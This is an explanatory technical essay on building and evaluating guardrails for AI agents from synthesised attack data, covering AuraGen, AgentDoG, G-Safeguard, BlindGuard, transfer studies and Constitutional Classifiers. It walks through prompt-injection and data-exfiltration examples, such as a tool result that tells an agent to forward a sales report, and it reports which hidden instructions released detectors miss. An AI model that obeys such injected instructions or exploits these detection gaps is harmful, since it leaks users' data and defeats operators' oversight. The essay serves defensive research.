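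A guardrail for a single agent needs a different kind of record, one that shows what the agent does with its tools. Huang and colleagues built a data generator called AuraGen to produce such records. Their guardrail checks a plan before the agent carries out any of it, so AuraGen's trajectories are lists of the tool calls an agent intends to make, and no tool ever runs.

AuraGen begins with a scenario that describes an environment, the available tools and any constraints. Huang and colleagues took some scenarios from websites that list MCP servers (programs that connect agents to outside tools) and others from OpenAI's GPT Store, for which they had to reconstruct the tools by hand. A language model uses the scenario to write a user's request and a safe plan for fulfilling it.

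The generator then draws one of eight risk categories, such as privacy violations, financial loss or unauthorised actions, and one of four ways to insert a risk. A model rewrites the safe plan to match, and the drawn category becomes the label.

For example, suppose a user asks an agent to send the March sales report to the finance team. The safe plan is to find the report, open it to check the month, and email it to finance. If the category is privacy violations, the four methods could give these results:

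- Changing a single step sends the email to an unknown outside address instead of to finance.
- Corrupting several consecutive steps makes the agent collect customer records from other folders, bundle them with the report and email the bundle to an outside address.
- Diverting to a new branch makes the agent abandon the task. It finds the report, uploads the whole folder to a public site and never writes to finance.
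- A bridged diversion changes the middle of the plan but keeps the original last step. The agent copies the report to an outside address and then emails it to finance as requested.

The bridged version is the hardest to notice, since anyone who checks only whether finance received the report will find nothing wrong.

A detector could still learn the wrong lesson from these examples. In all four risky plans, data leaves the company, and in the safe plan it doesn't. The detector could get every example right by treating any outside destination as an attack. A near-miss example, which looks risky but is harmless, closes off this shortcut:

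| Version | User's request | Plan | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Send the March report to finance | Find report, open it, email finance | Harmless |
| Risk inserted | Send the March report to finance | Find report, open it, send a copy to an outside address, email finance | Risky: privacy violation |
| Near miss | Send the March report to finance and to our auditor, at the address given | Find report, open it, send a copy to an outside address, email finance | Harmless |

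The last two plans contain the same actions, and only the request shows that one of them is authorised.

### Choosing the outcome before the run

*AgentDoG* (2026), a guardrail from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, is trained on longer records that include tool results and the agent's replies. For each record, the laboratory's generator draws one entry from each of three lists: where the risk comes from (8 entries), how the agent fails (14) and what harm follows (10). This gives 1,120 possible combinations. The generator also sets whether the agent resists the attack or succumbs to it, and picks candidate tools from a library of about 10,000. R-Judge, an earlier test set for agent safety, covers 114 tools.

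A planning model turns these choices into a task with a fixed sequence of steps and an exact point where the risk appears. Other models then write the user's request, the agent's actions and the tool results, one step at a time.

In the sales-report case, the generator might pick corrupted tool output as the source, not checking a tool's output as the failure, and loss of privacy as the harm. When the agent opens the report, the simulated tool returns the report's text with an added instruction to forward the report elsewhere. The agent recognises the instruction as an attack and ignores it if the plan calls for a safe outcome, and forwards the report if the plan calls for an unsafe one.

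Both records contain the same attack, but only the second has the label "unsafe". In the G-Safeguard data, by contrast, an attack agent has the label 1 whether or not it persuades anybody. A developer who pooled the two kinds of data without relabelling them would train a detector on contradictory labels.

The greater difference is that the victim's failure is also scripted. In a staged discussion, agent 2 switches to the wrong answer because agent 1's messages persuaded it, whereas in the *AgentDoG* data, the agent obeys the hidden instruction because the plan requires it to. Scripting gives the laboratory close control over how often each type of failure appears, including types that a real agent would rarely show. But the failures are written by a language model, and a real agent might fail differently, for example by forwarding half the report, or by asking the user about the instruction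 and then acting before receiving a reply.

StepGen, the data generator for a guardrail called StepGuard, extends the pairing of outcomes by generating a safe and an unsafe branch from the same beginning. In the sales-report case, both records would contain the same request, search and corrupted file, and would differ only from the agent's response onward. A detector could not infer the label from anything before the response, so it would have to learn from the response itself.

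### Filtering out bad examples

Models often write examples that make no sense or do not match their labels, so developers filter the output. AuraGen uses a second language model, called a reward model, to score each rewritten plan from 1 to 5 on five criteria:

- whether the inserted action fits logically into the sequence
- whether the next original step is still possible afterwards
- whether an attacker would gain more than the attack costs
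- whether the explanation of the risk is convincing
- whether the risk category is the best match

If the inserted action deleted the sales report, for instance, the agent could no longer email it to finance, and the plan would score poorly on the second criterion. Copying the report would not cause this problem. The third criterion is harder to justify. Huang and colleagues count an agent's own errors, such as hallucinations, among the risks that a guardrail should catch, but those errors benefit nobody, so applying the criterion strictly would exclude them and leave only purposeful attacks.

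The scores were of little use as simple cut-offs. Huang and colleagues trained detectors on 4,000 examples selected in different ways. Without a filter, the detector identified the right risk category for 55.6% of the harmful plans it caught. When they kept only plans that scored above 2 on every criterion, the figure was 54.1%. They then trained a small classifier on about 1,400 of the keep-or-discard decisions reviewers had made while building a test set. The classifier learned which patterns of scores went with discarded examples, and using it as the filter raised the figure to 60.2%.

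None of the filters made much difference to the share of harmful plans that the detector caught, which was 91.8% without a filter and 91.5% with the classifier. The classifier seems to have helped the detector assign the finer labels, but not distinguish harmful plans from harmless ones. Even that improvement needs some caution, because the classifier learned from decisions that reviewers made while building the test set Huang and colleagues use to evaluate their detectors. It sees only five scores per example, so it could not have memorised the test cases, but it may have selected training data that suited the same reviewers.

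The *AgentDoG* filter first uses ordinary programs to check that the turns are complete and in order, that the tools exist and that their inputs are valid. Rules and a language model together then check the content against the three labels drawn at the start. An unsafe record must also show the compromise in the steps after the attack, for example through a misused tool, blind trust in untrusted information or an identifiable path to harm.

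About 52% of the records pass the checks. Many of the other 48% have missing turns or unusable tool inputs rather than wrong labels. A developer who skipped the checks would train on a lot of faulty data.

### Categories nobody listed

A generator that samples evenly from a list of categories can produce data that looks comprehensive even when the list is incomplete. Comparing the lists behind AuraGen and *AgentDoG* shows gaps in both. AuraGen has a category for poor logging and accountability, which has no clear counterpart in *AgentDoG*. *AgentDoG* has categories for physical harm and for failing to act when action is needed, and AuraGen has no category for either.

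Neither scheme lists a message from another agent as a source of risk. Both were designed around a single agent with a user, an environment and tools. A record of agent 2 adopting agent 1's wrong answer might fit under "unreliable information", but a generator that samples from these lists would produce one only by chance.

The structure of a list of risk categories matters as well as its length. *AgentDoG* criticises earlier schemes for treating prompt injection and unauthorised access as alternatives, when the first is a source of risk and the second is a result. AuraGen's list has this problem because it has separate categories for "external adversarial attack", which includes prompt injection, and "unintended or unauthorized actions". A plan in which an injected instruction causes an unauthorised payment could reasonably have either label, or a third one for financial loss. The detectors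 trained on this data were much better at detecting harmful plans than at choosing the right category, and overlapping categories are one likely reason.

Separate lists for source, failure and harm avoid much of the overlap, but because each list is sampled independently, some of the 1,120 combinations make little sense. The planning model then has to write a scenario in which, say, a misleading tool description leads to wasteful execution and then to emotional harm. The filter can remove the least plausible results, but it cannot add combinations that the lists do not contain.

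### Labels that record an intention

A generated plan's label initially records what the model was told to write. For example, the injection model might be told to add a privacy violation to the sales-report plan, and respond by adding a step that sends a copy of the report to an outside address. If that address belongs to the company's own accountants, according to another part of the scenario, the plan may be harmless but is still labelled "risky".

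Staged discussions have a similar problem. An agent told to argue for C might refuse, or might argue so weakly that its message reads like ordinary doubt. The label "attack agent" is still correct about who controls the agent, but it is less useful for training because the cross-entropy loss then raises the score of a message with no visible sign of an attack. Enough of these examples would teach the detector to suspect harmless disagreement.

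Requiring visible evidence, as *AgentDoG* does for unsafe records, deals with most of these cases, but it also removes attacks that succeeded without leaving clear traces. A detector trained on the remaining data will have learned mostly from obvious compromises, even though operators need more help with the less obvious ones.

AuraGen checks its harmless examples less than its risky ones. The reward model scores the plans that contain an inserted risk, but the original plans are labelled harmless because the model that wrote them was told to write safe plans. If that model occasionally wrote a plan that shared more data than the user had asked for, the plan would appear in the training set as normal behaviour.

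### Models that check their own work

The same language model, or close relatives of it, can generate the examples, filter them and be trained on them. AuraGen comes close to this. Huang and colleagues used Mixtral-8x22B to polish the scenarios and write the training data, a version of the smaller Ministral-8B to filter the examples, and another version as the detector. Mistral developed all of these models, but the filter was trained to score plans using scores from DeepSeek-R1, which another company developed.

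This kind of circularity can do harm in two ways. The first is through shared habits. If the writing model tends to describe inserted actions in slightly different language from ordinary ones, a related filter may find nothing odd about the wording, and the detector can use it as a shortcut. The second is through shared blind spots, because a model that does not recognise some kind of attack will neither write it nor object to its absence. (Methods that add noise to embeddings, as BlindGuard does, avoid the writing stage but bring in assumptions of their own.)

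Despite the circularity, a detector can be more accurate than the model that wrote its training data. Huang and colleagues tested Mixtral-8x22B as a detector, without extra training, on 671 risky and 1,001 harmless plans. It caught 99.9% of the risky plans, but its overall accuracy was 40.9%, which implies that it flagged all but about 14 of the harmless ones. The small detector trained on Mixtral's examples had an accuracy of about 95%. Mixtral is evidently much better at writing risky plans on request than at telling them from harmless ones, and the labels come from the requests.

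Another possible explanation is that the detector learned to recognise insertions instead of risks, because the test plans were made with the same four insertion methods as the training data. Huang and colleagues reduced this danger by using eight open models, including Mixtral-8x22B, from five developers to write the test plans. Often one model wrote the safe version and another inserted the risk.

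Developers often generate attack data with many models, which should dilute the habits of any one model. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), which presents a guardrail for agents, lists 74 open models as generators, including versions of DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi. All 74 could still omit the same kind of attack, and using many models does not check whether the labels are correct.

*BARRED*, a method for training guardrails on custom policies, checks its labels by having several agents debate whether each one is correct. In ablation experiments, which remove parts of the method to measure their effect, the debate was critical to label quality. However, debate is not an independent check, because agents built on similar models may agree on a label through a shared misunderstanding. Wynn and colleagues also found that debate often moved agents from right answers to wrong ones, even with no attack involved.

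### What people found when they checked

Human reviewers can check synthesised data independently of the models, and both of the large pipelines used some. Huang and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1's scores with human scores on five criteria in three groups of examples. The 15 correlations ranged from 0.46 to 0.88, and all but one were above 0.65, so DeepSeek-R1 ranked the examples much as people did.

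Two sets of scores can correlate highly and still differ. If DeepSeek-R1 gave every example one point more than a person would, the correlation would be perfect, but a cut-off at 2 would keep many examples that the person would reject. AuraGen's filter is also a step further from the human scores, because it is a smaller model trained on 300 examples that DeepSeek-R1 had scored. Its average error on each criterion was below 1.1 points. Huang and colleagues regard this as small, but on a scale from 1 to 5, an error of about one point can easily put an example on the wrong side of a cut-off. This may be why the simple cut-offs helped so little.

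Most of the human effort described in *AgentDoG* went into ATBench, a test set of 500 records written with the same method as the training data but with different tools. Four models from different developers first judged each record safe or unsafe. They all agreed on 273 records and split on the other 227 (45%). Human reviewers checked a random fifth of the unanimous cases, about 55 records, and confirmed all of them. This is good evidence that errors are uncommon among the unanimous cases, although the true error rate could still be up to about 5%. Two reviewers examined each split case, and a third decided when they disagreed.

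Huang and colleagues were similarly strict with their test set, where all three reviewers had to approve each pair of safe and risky plans. Their roughly 20,000 training examples had no comparable review, and the more than 100,000 records synthesised for *AgentDoG* went through automated checks. Prioritising test sets makes sense because one wrong test label distorts every later comparison, while training can usually tolerate some wrong labels. But this means the reassuring results from human review describe cleaner data than the detectors learned from. If four strong models disagreed on 45% of the test records, the training records probably contain many equally ambiguous cases that nobody resolved by hand. Disagreement does not prove that the planned label was wrong, so the error rate in the training data could be anywhere from low to substantial.

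A reviewer could narrow that range by checking a random sample of the training labels. Checking 300 labels at five minutes each would take 25 hours, far less than the 320 hours needed to label the discussions described at the start of this section. If the reviewer found 30 mistakes, the error rate in the whole set would probably be between 7% and 14%.

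## Do defences trained on synthesised attacks recognise other attacks?

A detector can miss real attacks even if every staged attack in its training data is labelled correctly. Suppose a developer stages 800 discussions in which agent 1 has instructions to argue for a wrong answer, and the trained detector finds agent 1 almost every time. The first real attacker instead puts a false document in agent 3's memory. Agent 3 cites the document in an ordinary tone, and its messages have little in common with agent 1's arguments. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data a detector was trained on and the data it receives in use.

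Most detectors perform worse on attacks that differ from those they were trained on, but the drop ranges from almost nothing to nearly complete failure. It depends on whether the new attacks share the features the detector learned to rely on. Training on synthesised attacks can help a detector learn features that new attacks share, but cannot guarantee that it will.

### What the theory allows

Ben-David, Blitzer, Crammer and colleagues (2010), in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*, proved a limit on how much damage a shift can do. Call the training data the source and the data in use the target. For any detector that a given training method can produce,

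target error ≤ source error + D + λ.

The source error is the share of training-type examples that the detector gets wrong. D measures how far the source and the target differ in ways that matter to detectors of this type. To find it, take two detectors that the method could produce and compare how often they disagree on the source with how often they disagree on the target. D is the largest such gap over all possible pairs. (The original theorem writes D as half of a quantity called a divergence.)

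For example, one detector might flag agents that repeat the same claim in every message, and another might flag agents that use certain stock phrases. In the staged data the attackers do both, so the two detectors disagree on only 2% of agents. In the target data the attackers repeat themselves but don't use the phrases, and the detectors disagree on 30%, so D is at least 0.28. A developer with only the staged data would have almost no reason to prefer either detector, although the one that relies on phrases will miss many of the new attacks.

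The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error that any single detector can achieve on the source and target data. It is large when the two datasets follow different labelling rules, for instance if every attempted attack counts as an attack in the simulation but the operator counts only successful ones. No detector can then classify similar messages correctly in both datasets.

More staged examples can lower the source error, and more varied ones can lower D if they resemble the attacks that operators meet. In the example above, a few hundred staged attacks without the stock phrases would be enough to show which detector is better. But generating more data under the same labelling rule does not lower λ. To lower λ, the developer has to change the rule or give the detector information it lacks.

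The terms are also difficult to estimate. A developer can estimate D from unlabelled target data, but needs labels to estimate λ. Even the estimate of D may be misleading, because a deployed system's logs contain mostly normal work. Comparing them with a simulation mainly tests whether the simulated normal conversations, rather than the simulated attacks, are realistic.

The theorem gives only an upper limit on the target error. With a source error of 2%, a D of 0.28 and a λ of 3%, the target error is at most 33%, but it could also be 2%. The theorem also counts all errors equally, which makes it poorly suited to rare attacks. If one agent in 1,000 is under attack, a detector that never raises an alarm has a target error of only 0.1%.

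One experiment suggests how loose the limit can be in practice. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, trained a classifier to tell a standard set of prompt injections from three other sets of attacks. It separated each of the three from the standard set almost perfectly, with AUCs of 0.99 to 1.00, so a measure like D would be close to its maximum for each. Yet three publicly released detectors missed 1% to 14% of the attacks in one of these sets and 69% to 97% in another. How different the attacks looked did not predict how many the detectors would miss, so the only way to find out is to test the detectors on other attacks.

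### Training on one attack and testing on another

Miao and colleagues trained G-Safeguard, the supervised defence for multi-agent systems, on prompt injection and tested it on memory attacks, using CSQA questions. They ran the same test on BlindGuard, their own defence, which learns from normal conversations. The table compares the results with those from their main experiments, where G-Safeguard learned from labelled attack data. Each cell gives AUC, then ASR@3, both in per cent.

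| Graph | No defence (ASR@3 only) | G-Safeguard, main experiments | G-Safeguard, trained on prompt injection | BlindGuard, same transfer test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 26.7 | 94.7 / 7.7 | 59.6 / 19.0 | 73.3 / 9.0 |
| Tree | 21.3 | 93.8 / 6.7 | 60.4 / 16.7 | 78.7 / 8.0 |
| Star | 27.0 | 96.4 / 1.7 | 64.0 / 10.7 | 75.6 / 7.3 |
| Random | 24.0 | 95.6 / 5.0 | 60.4 / 13.3 | 78.2 / 13.3 |

The average AUC of G-Safeguard, a supervised detector, falls from 95% to 61%, not far above guessing, when its training doesn't cover the attack. BlindGuard averages 76%, about the same as in the main experiments, so it is clearly better than G-Safeguard on these attacks but clearly worse on those G-Safeguard was trained on.

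An AUC of 61% can be converted into an approximate number of attackers found. Miao and colleagues describe flagging exactly three agents as part of their AUC calculation, and nearly all their published values fit systems of eight agents scored on those flags. With three attackers and five normal agents, a recall of r means a false-positive rate of 0.6 × (1 − r). The AUC of a single yes-or-no decision is the average of recall and one minus the false-positive rate, which here is 0.2 + 0.8r. On this reading, G-Safeguard found on average about 2.8 of the three attackers in the main experiments and 1.5 in the transfer test. BlindGuard found 2.1, and choosing three agents at random would find 1.1.

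Averaged over the four graphs, ASR@3 was 25% without a defence, 15% with G-Safeguard trained on the wrong attack, and 5% with G-Safeguard in the main experiments. The wrongly trained version kept about half of the benefit although its flags were only slightly better than random, partly because a defence that always cuts off three of eight agents will often cut off an attacker by luck. This is one reason to be careful about treating a lower ASR as evidence that a detector generalises.

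This is the most direct evidence there is on whether G-Safeguard recognises unfamiliar attacks, but it is limited. The developers of a competing defence ran the test, and it covers only one pair of attack types, with training on one and testing on the other but not the reverse. It also doesn't show how well G-Safeguard would do if it was trained on both prompt injection and tool attacks and then tested on memory attacks, which is closer to what a sensible developer would do.

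G-Safeguard seems to lose much less of its effectiveness when the new attack is closer to the ones it was trained on. In another experiment, Miao and colleagues had the prompt-injection attackers coordinate with each other. ASR@3 was between 27.5% and 35.7% without a defence, and between 19.7% and 21.4% with G-Safeguard. For ordinary prompt injection, ASR@3 with G-Safeguard was about 19%. G-Safeguard was probably trained only on the ordinary version, and if so, it worked well against a variation that wasn't in its training data.

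### Holding out a whole dataset

*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), by Fomin of the security company Zenity, tested transfer on a much larger scale, with single prompts instead of conversations between agents. It used 18 public datasets with about 105,000 examples, 47% of them malicious. The malicious examples include jailbreaks (prompts that try to make a model ignore its safety rules), instructions hidden in emails and tool results, direct requests for harmful content, and attempts to extract a password. The harmless examples include ordinary questions and emails from the energy company Enron.

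The detectors in this study are simple classifiers that use a language model's activations, the long list of numbers it computes at each step as it reads a prompt. Fomin took the activations from the end of the user's message and used logistic regression, a standard method, to learn a weight for each number. The detector multiplies each number by its weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability of attack.

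Fomin then tested the detectors in two ways. Ordinary cross-validation shuffles all the examples, splits them into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth. Every dataset therefore appears in both training and testing. Leave-one-dataset-out testing removes an entire dataset from training and uses only that dataset for the test, then repeats this for each of the others. (Fomin merged one very small dataset into a similar one, so there were 17 rounds.) The two methods gave these AUCs, in per cent:

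| Model that supplied the activations | Cross-validation | Leave one dataset out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.6 | 91.2 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 99.9 | 92.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 99.8 | 84.5 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 99.8 | 82.9 |

Fomin reports a gap of 8.0 to 16.5 points, although the rounded figures for the smallest model imply nearly 17. All four detectors look almost perfect under cross-validation, so cross-validation also hides the large differences between them.

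Results on some individual datasets were worse than the averages. With Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on a mixed collection of malicious and harmless prompts fell from 94.5% when the training data included other examples from that collection to 69.1% when it included none. On the Enron emails, accuracy fell from 99.2% to 82.6%, so the share of ordinary emails that raised a false alarm rose from about one in 125 to one in six. The results also varied unpredictably between models. The detector based on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, the collection behind G-Safeguard's tool attacks, while the one based on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none.

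Training a detector on other datasets of the same type of attack may greatly improve its accuracy on a new dataset, or not improve it at all. When Fomin held out all three collections of hidden instructions together, accuracy on them was 61.6%, compared with 62.3% when only one was held out at a time. Training on two of the collections apparently did almost nothing to help the detector recognise the third. But accuracy on direct requests for harmful content fell from 71% to 45% when both collections of those requests were held out together.

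#### Recognising the dataset instead of the attack

Eleven of the 17 datasets contain only attacks or only harmless prompts, so any feature that identifies one of these datasets also reveals the label. For instance, if the training data contain thousands of harmless Enron emails, a detector can do well by treating the layout of an email as a sign of safety, but this fails when somebody sends an attack by email.

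The datasets are easy to tell apart. A classifier trained to identify which dataset an example came from was right 89% of the time when it used the same activations as the detector, and 96.6% of the time when it used a more interpretable set of features computed from the activations.

To test whether the detectors rely on such clues, Fomin compared each interpretable feature's weight in a detector trained on all the datasets with its weight when each dataset was left out in turn. A feature that reflects attacks in general should keep its weight. One feature kept only 3% of its weight when one dataset was left out, so its apparent value came almost entirely from that dataset. Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if it lost more than half its weight in this way. By this measure, 14 of the 50 most important features (28%) were shortcuts for Llama-3.1-8B, and 44% were for Gemma-3-27B. The cut-off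 of one half is arbitrary, and other reasonable choices give shares from 14% to 56%.

These shortcuts may not cause the gap. When Fomin removed all 14 from the Llama-based detector, AUC changed by only 0.1 points because other features took over their role, so Fomin does not claim that the shortcuts explain the gap. The one-sided datasets do not explain all of it either. On five datasets that contain a real mixture of attacks and harmless prompts, the gap in accuracy was still 12.5 points.

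Fomin tried seven standard remedies. One trains the detector so that a second classifier cannot predict which dataset an example came from. Others give small datasets more weight, balance the categories or classes, or delete the shortcut features. The remedies changed accuracy on held-out datasets by between -1.75 and +0.7 points. None came close to solving the problem, though Fomin did not search exhaustively for the best settings, so better versions may exist.

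Removing the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset gave the worst result. It raised accuracy on one collection of email attacks by 21 points but lowered it on InjecAgent by 34. Removing 16 random directions had almost no effect. Some of the information that identifies a dataset probably also helps to identify attacks. For example, hidden instructions in tool results come with the layout of a tool result, and a detector that loses information about the layout may also lose information about where the instruction is.

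#### Is synthesis to blame?

Fomin found differences between datasets in a collection that mixes synthesised and human data, but did not compare the two kinds. The results therefore don't show that synthesised data transfer worse. Some of the datasets with large gaps were written by people. The Enron emails are real correspondence, and the password attacks, where accuracy fell from 99.5% to 79.4%, come from people playing a game. Human data evidently have their own quirks, such as a common topic, a fixed layout or the rules of a contest.

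A fair comparison would train one detector on synthesised attacks and another on the same number of human ones, then test both on attacks from a third source. Fomin's study still helps in interpreting results from synthesised test sets. The 95% accuracy of Huang and colleagues' detector, for instance, is more like a cross-validation score than a score on a held-out dataset, because the training and test plans share their insertion methods. Fomin points out that the leave-one-dataset-out method can also overestimate performance if several datasets construct attacks in the same way. Holding out one of five datasets from a single generator, for example, would barely test whether a detector recognises other attacks.

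### Artefacts in simulated network traffic

Simulation itself can create a shortcut, as an older case shows. In 1998 and 1999, the Lincoln Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built test data for software that detects computer intrusions, with funding from DARPA, the US military's research agency. The laboratory simulated the network traffic of an air force base, inserted attacks at known times, and used those times to label the data.

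McHugh (2000), in *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems*, objected that the laboratory had not shown that its normal traffic resembled real traffic. If it didn't, the false-alarm rates researchers measured on the data would be weak evidence of the rates on a working network.

*An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data for Network Anomaly Detection* (Mahoney and Chan, 2003) then reported specific flaws in the data. Every packet sent over the internet carries a counter that each router on its path lowers by one. In the simulated traffic, the counter values 126 and 253 appeared only in attacks, while most normal packets had 127 or 254, apparently because the laboratory ran the attacks and the normal traffic on different machines. A detector could therefore catch these attacks using a counter value unrelated to what the attacker was doing.

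When Mahoney and Chan mixed in real traffic from a university server, the five detectors they tested caught fewer attacks, but the reasons for the remaining detections were more plausible. Adding real normal traffic exposed the less plausible detections without the need for any real attacks.

Staged discussions between agents could easily contain similar artefacts, for example if every attack agent receives nearly the same instructions and so uses the same phrases. A detector that learned those phrases would do very well on new attacks from the same template and badly on those from another. G-Safeguard's transfer test results fit this pattern, but they also fit the simpler explanation that memory attacks and prompt injection produce different behaviour.

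### Missed attacks that look safe

A detector that fails on unfamiliar attacks would do less harm if its scores indicated uncertainty, because the operator could send uncertain cases to a person. Biswas tested whether scores do this for three released detectors (ProtectAI-v2 and two sizes of Meta's Prompt-Guard-2) and a language model asked to judge whether each input contained an injection. Biswas fixed each detector's threshold at the level where 1% of the harmless prompts in a standard benchmark would raise an alarm. The table shows the percentage of attacks each detector missed.

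| Detector | Direct injection (used for the threshold) | Jailbreaks | Harmful text hidden in documents | Harmless-looking instructions hidden in documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2 | 55 | 14 | 65 | 69 |
| Prompt-Guard-2, larger | 53 | 1 | 22 | 69 |
| Prompt-Guard-2, smaller | 84 | 8 | 90 | 97 |
| Language model as judge | 31 | 8 | 47 | 81 |

The last column contains instructions that take over the model's task without asking for anything obviously harmful, for example by making the model answer in another language. All four detectors missed most of them. A controlled comparison suggested that the released detectors react more to harmful wording than to instructions that shouldn't be there.

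The missed attacks had very low scores. Biswas measured how close these scores were to "certainly safe" on a scale from 0 to 1, and found averages of 0.99 to 1.00 for every detector and every set of attacks with enough misses to measure. The released detectors' low thresholds partly explain this result. They were between 0.004 and 0.028, so any attack these detectors missed had to score below 0.028. Biswas acknowledges this and adds that most misses scored well below the threshold, with averages of roughly 0.001 to 0.007.

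The calibration results are more convincing because they include all the attacks, not just the missed ones. A detector is well calibrated if its scores match the actual frequency of attacks, so that about 10% of the inputs with a score of 0.1 are attacks. The calibration error is the average gap between score and frequency. For the larger Prompt-Guard-2 on harmful text in documents, the error was only 0.062 over all inputs but 0.907 on the attacks alone.

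The contrast arises because that test contained only 60 attacks and 778 harmless documents. A detector that gave every document a score of zero would have an overall calibration error of 60/838, or about 0.07, but an error of 1 on the attacks. Its overall error would be even lower if attacks were rarer. A low overall calibration error therefore does not show that low-scoring inputs are safe, and sending only uncertain cases to a person would let most of the missed attacks through.

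Moving the threshold would fix some of these failures but not others. The language model's AUC on the harmless-looking instructions was 91%, and it flagged only 0.1% of harmless documents, so a lower threshold would have caught more attacks with few extra false alarms. The released detectors had AUCs between 42% and 63% on the same instructions. When Biswas reset their thresholds to allow 1% false alarms on the new documents, the detectors missed 68% to 100% of the attacks hidden in documents. No threshold would have worked because their scores did not separate the attacks from the harmless documents well enough.

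Biswas also trained a detector on the direct injections and tried it on documents. It flagged nearly every document, whether or not the document contained an attack. Biswas dropped the detector from the study because it had learned to recognise an unfamiliar type of text rather than an injection. An operator would easily notice this failure, because almost every document would raise an alarm, whereas the confident misses raise none.

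Biswas ran the attacks hidden in documents on two small language models, and 41% of them worked on one and 43% on the other. The attacks that the detectors missed were about as likely to work as those they caught. The main gaps in the evidence are that all the hidden instructions come from one collection, and that the study cannot show whether synthesised training data contributed to the detectors' failures, because Biswas used the released detectors as they were.

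### Where synthesised training data have worked

The best evidence that a detector trained on synthesised data can stop attacks that people invent later comes from Constitutional Classifiers, a defence from the AI company Anthropic. They are meant to keep a chatbot from giving out dangerous information, especially about chemical and biological weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong, Mu and colleagues (2025) began with a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. Language models then generated examples of each kind, and the team produced more by translating these examples and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. The team used these data to train one classifier that checks what users write and another that checks the chatbot's answers.

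Human testers spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a prototype, and none found a single technique that produced detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. The prototype refused too many harmless requests, but a later version raised the refusal rate on real traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. In a public trial of the defence in February 2025, four of 339 participants got past all eight levels.

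*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports better results for the successor system. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, no attack produced answers to all eight target questions as detailed as those of an unprotected model, and the system refused only 0.05% of real traffic. Anthropic organised these tests itself, and the main measure counts only techniques that work on every question, so it misses those that work on one or two. Still, this is a much harder test than a held-out part of the training data, because attackers who adapt to a defence usually lower its measured performance.

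These results probably differ from G-Safeguard's largely because the detectors look for different things. A new jailbreak may use unfamiliar wording, but to succeed it must still get the chatbot to write the forbidden information, and a classifier that reads the answers can recognise that information however the attacker obtained it. In the theorem's terms, the source and the target may differ greatly in their prompts but much less in the content that determines the label. A developer can also specify the forbidden content in advance.

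Many attacks on agents have no fixed content that a classifier could recognise. A wrong answer to a quiz question looks like any other answer, and a payment to an outside account may be exactly what the user asked for. Constitutional Classifiers are therefore good evidence for synthesising data about recognisable harmful content, such as instructions for making a weapon, but much weaker evidence for synthesising data to detect an agent that misleads its colleagues.

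*State Machine Guided Multi-Relational Synthetic Data from Logs for Anomaly Detection* (Khanal and Narayan, 2026) provides a different kind of support, because it tests synthesised training data on real failures. It uses logs from two supercomputing systems, a data-processing framework and a cloud platform. The system first works out from the real logs which stages a task goes through and which stage can follow which. For a cloud server, these stages might be receiving a request, choosing a machine, connecting it to the network and starting it, with occasional errors and retries. Language models then write new logs that follow the permitted sequences, including more of the rare ones.

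Khanal and Narayan added the synthetic logs to the real training data and tested the resulting detector only on unseen real logs. They measured the area under the precision–recall curve, which is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall and suits rare events better than AUC does. With the synthetic logs, this area rose from 0.612 to 0.742, and from 0.331 to 0.511 on rare events. At the threshold that catches 95% of anomalies, the false-positive rate fell from 13.8% to 8.7%.

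Detection results depended heavily on the method of synthesis. Most of the 14 other methods of altering or generating data in the comparison helped a little, but two that blend existing examples scored 0.579 and 0.603, worse than no synthesis. When Khanal and Narayan removed the model of stages from their own system, its score fell from 0.742 to 0.643, and only 71% of the steps in the resulting logs were permitted, compared with 98.5% in the full system. Realism alone was also not enough, since one competing generator produced logs that a classifier could not easily distinguish from real ones, but they improved detection by only 0.01.

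Khanal and Narayan report a score for how easily a classifier can tell synthetic logs from real ones. They give this score even for the detector trained without synthetic logs, where there was nothing to compare. Their reference list also contains an unfinished placeholder. For these reasons, somebody should replicate the improvement before developers rely on its size.

The server failures in the study are also easier to synthesise than attacks. They are not deliberately disguised, and they follow from how the system works, so a generator that has learned the permitted steps can produce believable new examples. The study also used synthetic logs to supplement real ones, not to replace them. An operator of AI agents could probably recover the normal stages of a task from its own records in the same way, but if those records contain no attacks, someone would still have to invent attacks for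 the generator.

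## Can a defence learn from normal behaviour alone?

An operator whose records contain no known attacks can still use them to train a detector, which learns how agents normally behave and flags departures from that. BlindGuard, which Miao and colleagues released in August 2025 and presented at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2026, works this way. It needs no examples of real or staged attacks, but its training still requires a contrast to normal behaviour, so it creates artificial anomalies by adding random noise to normal messages. It therefore relies on an assumption about what attacks look like instead of on labels. This assumption works fairly well on the usual benchmarks, and later defences use better ones, but they all depend on the normal data being free of attacks.

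### How BlindGuard works

Suppose again that five agents form a chain, and that after round one agent 1 argues for C while the other four argue for B. BlindGuard converts each agent's reply into an embedding, then describes each agent with three embeddings: its own, the average of its neighbours' and the average of the whole system's. If arguments for B have the embedding (0.9, 0.1) and arguments for C have (0.2, 0.8), the description of agent 2 is (0.9, 0.1) for itself, (0.55, 0.45) for its neighbours and (0.76, 0.24) for the system. Agent 4's description differs only in the neighbours' average, which is (0.9, 0.1) because both its neighbours argue for B. The system average is the same for every agent, so it cannot distinguish one agent from another by itself, but it lets the detector compare each agent with the group. A small neural network turns the three embeddings into one list of numbers,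 z.

Training uses only discussions without attacks. In each discussion, BlindGuard selects some agents at random and corrupts their embeddings with the formula

x̃ = x + α‖x‖ · ε/‖ε‖.

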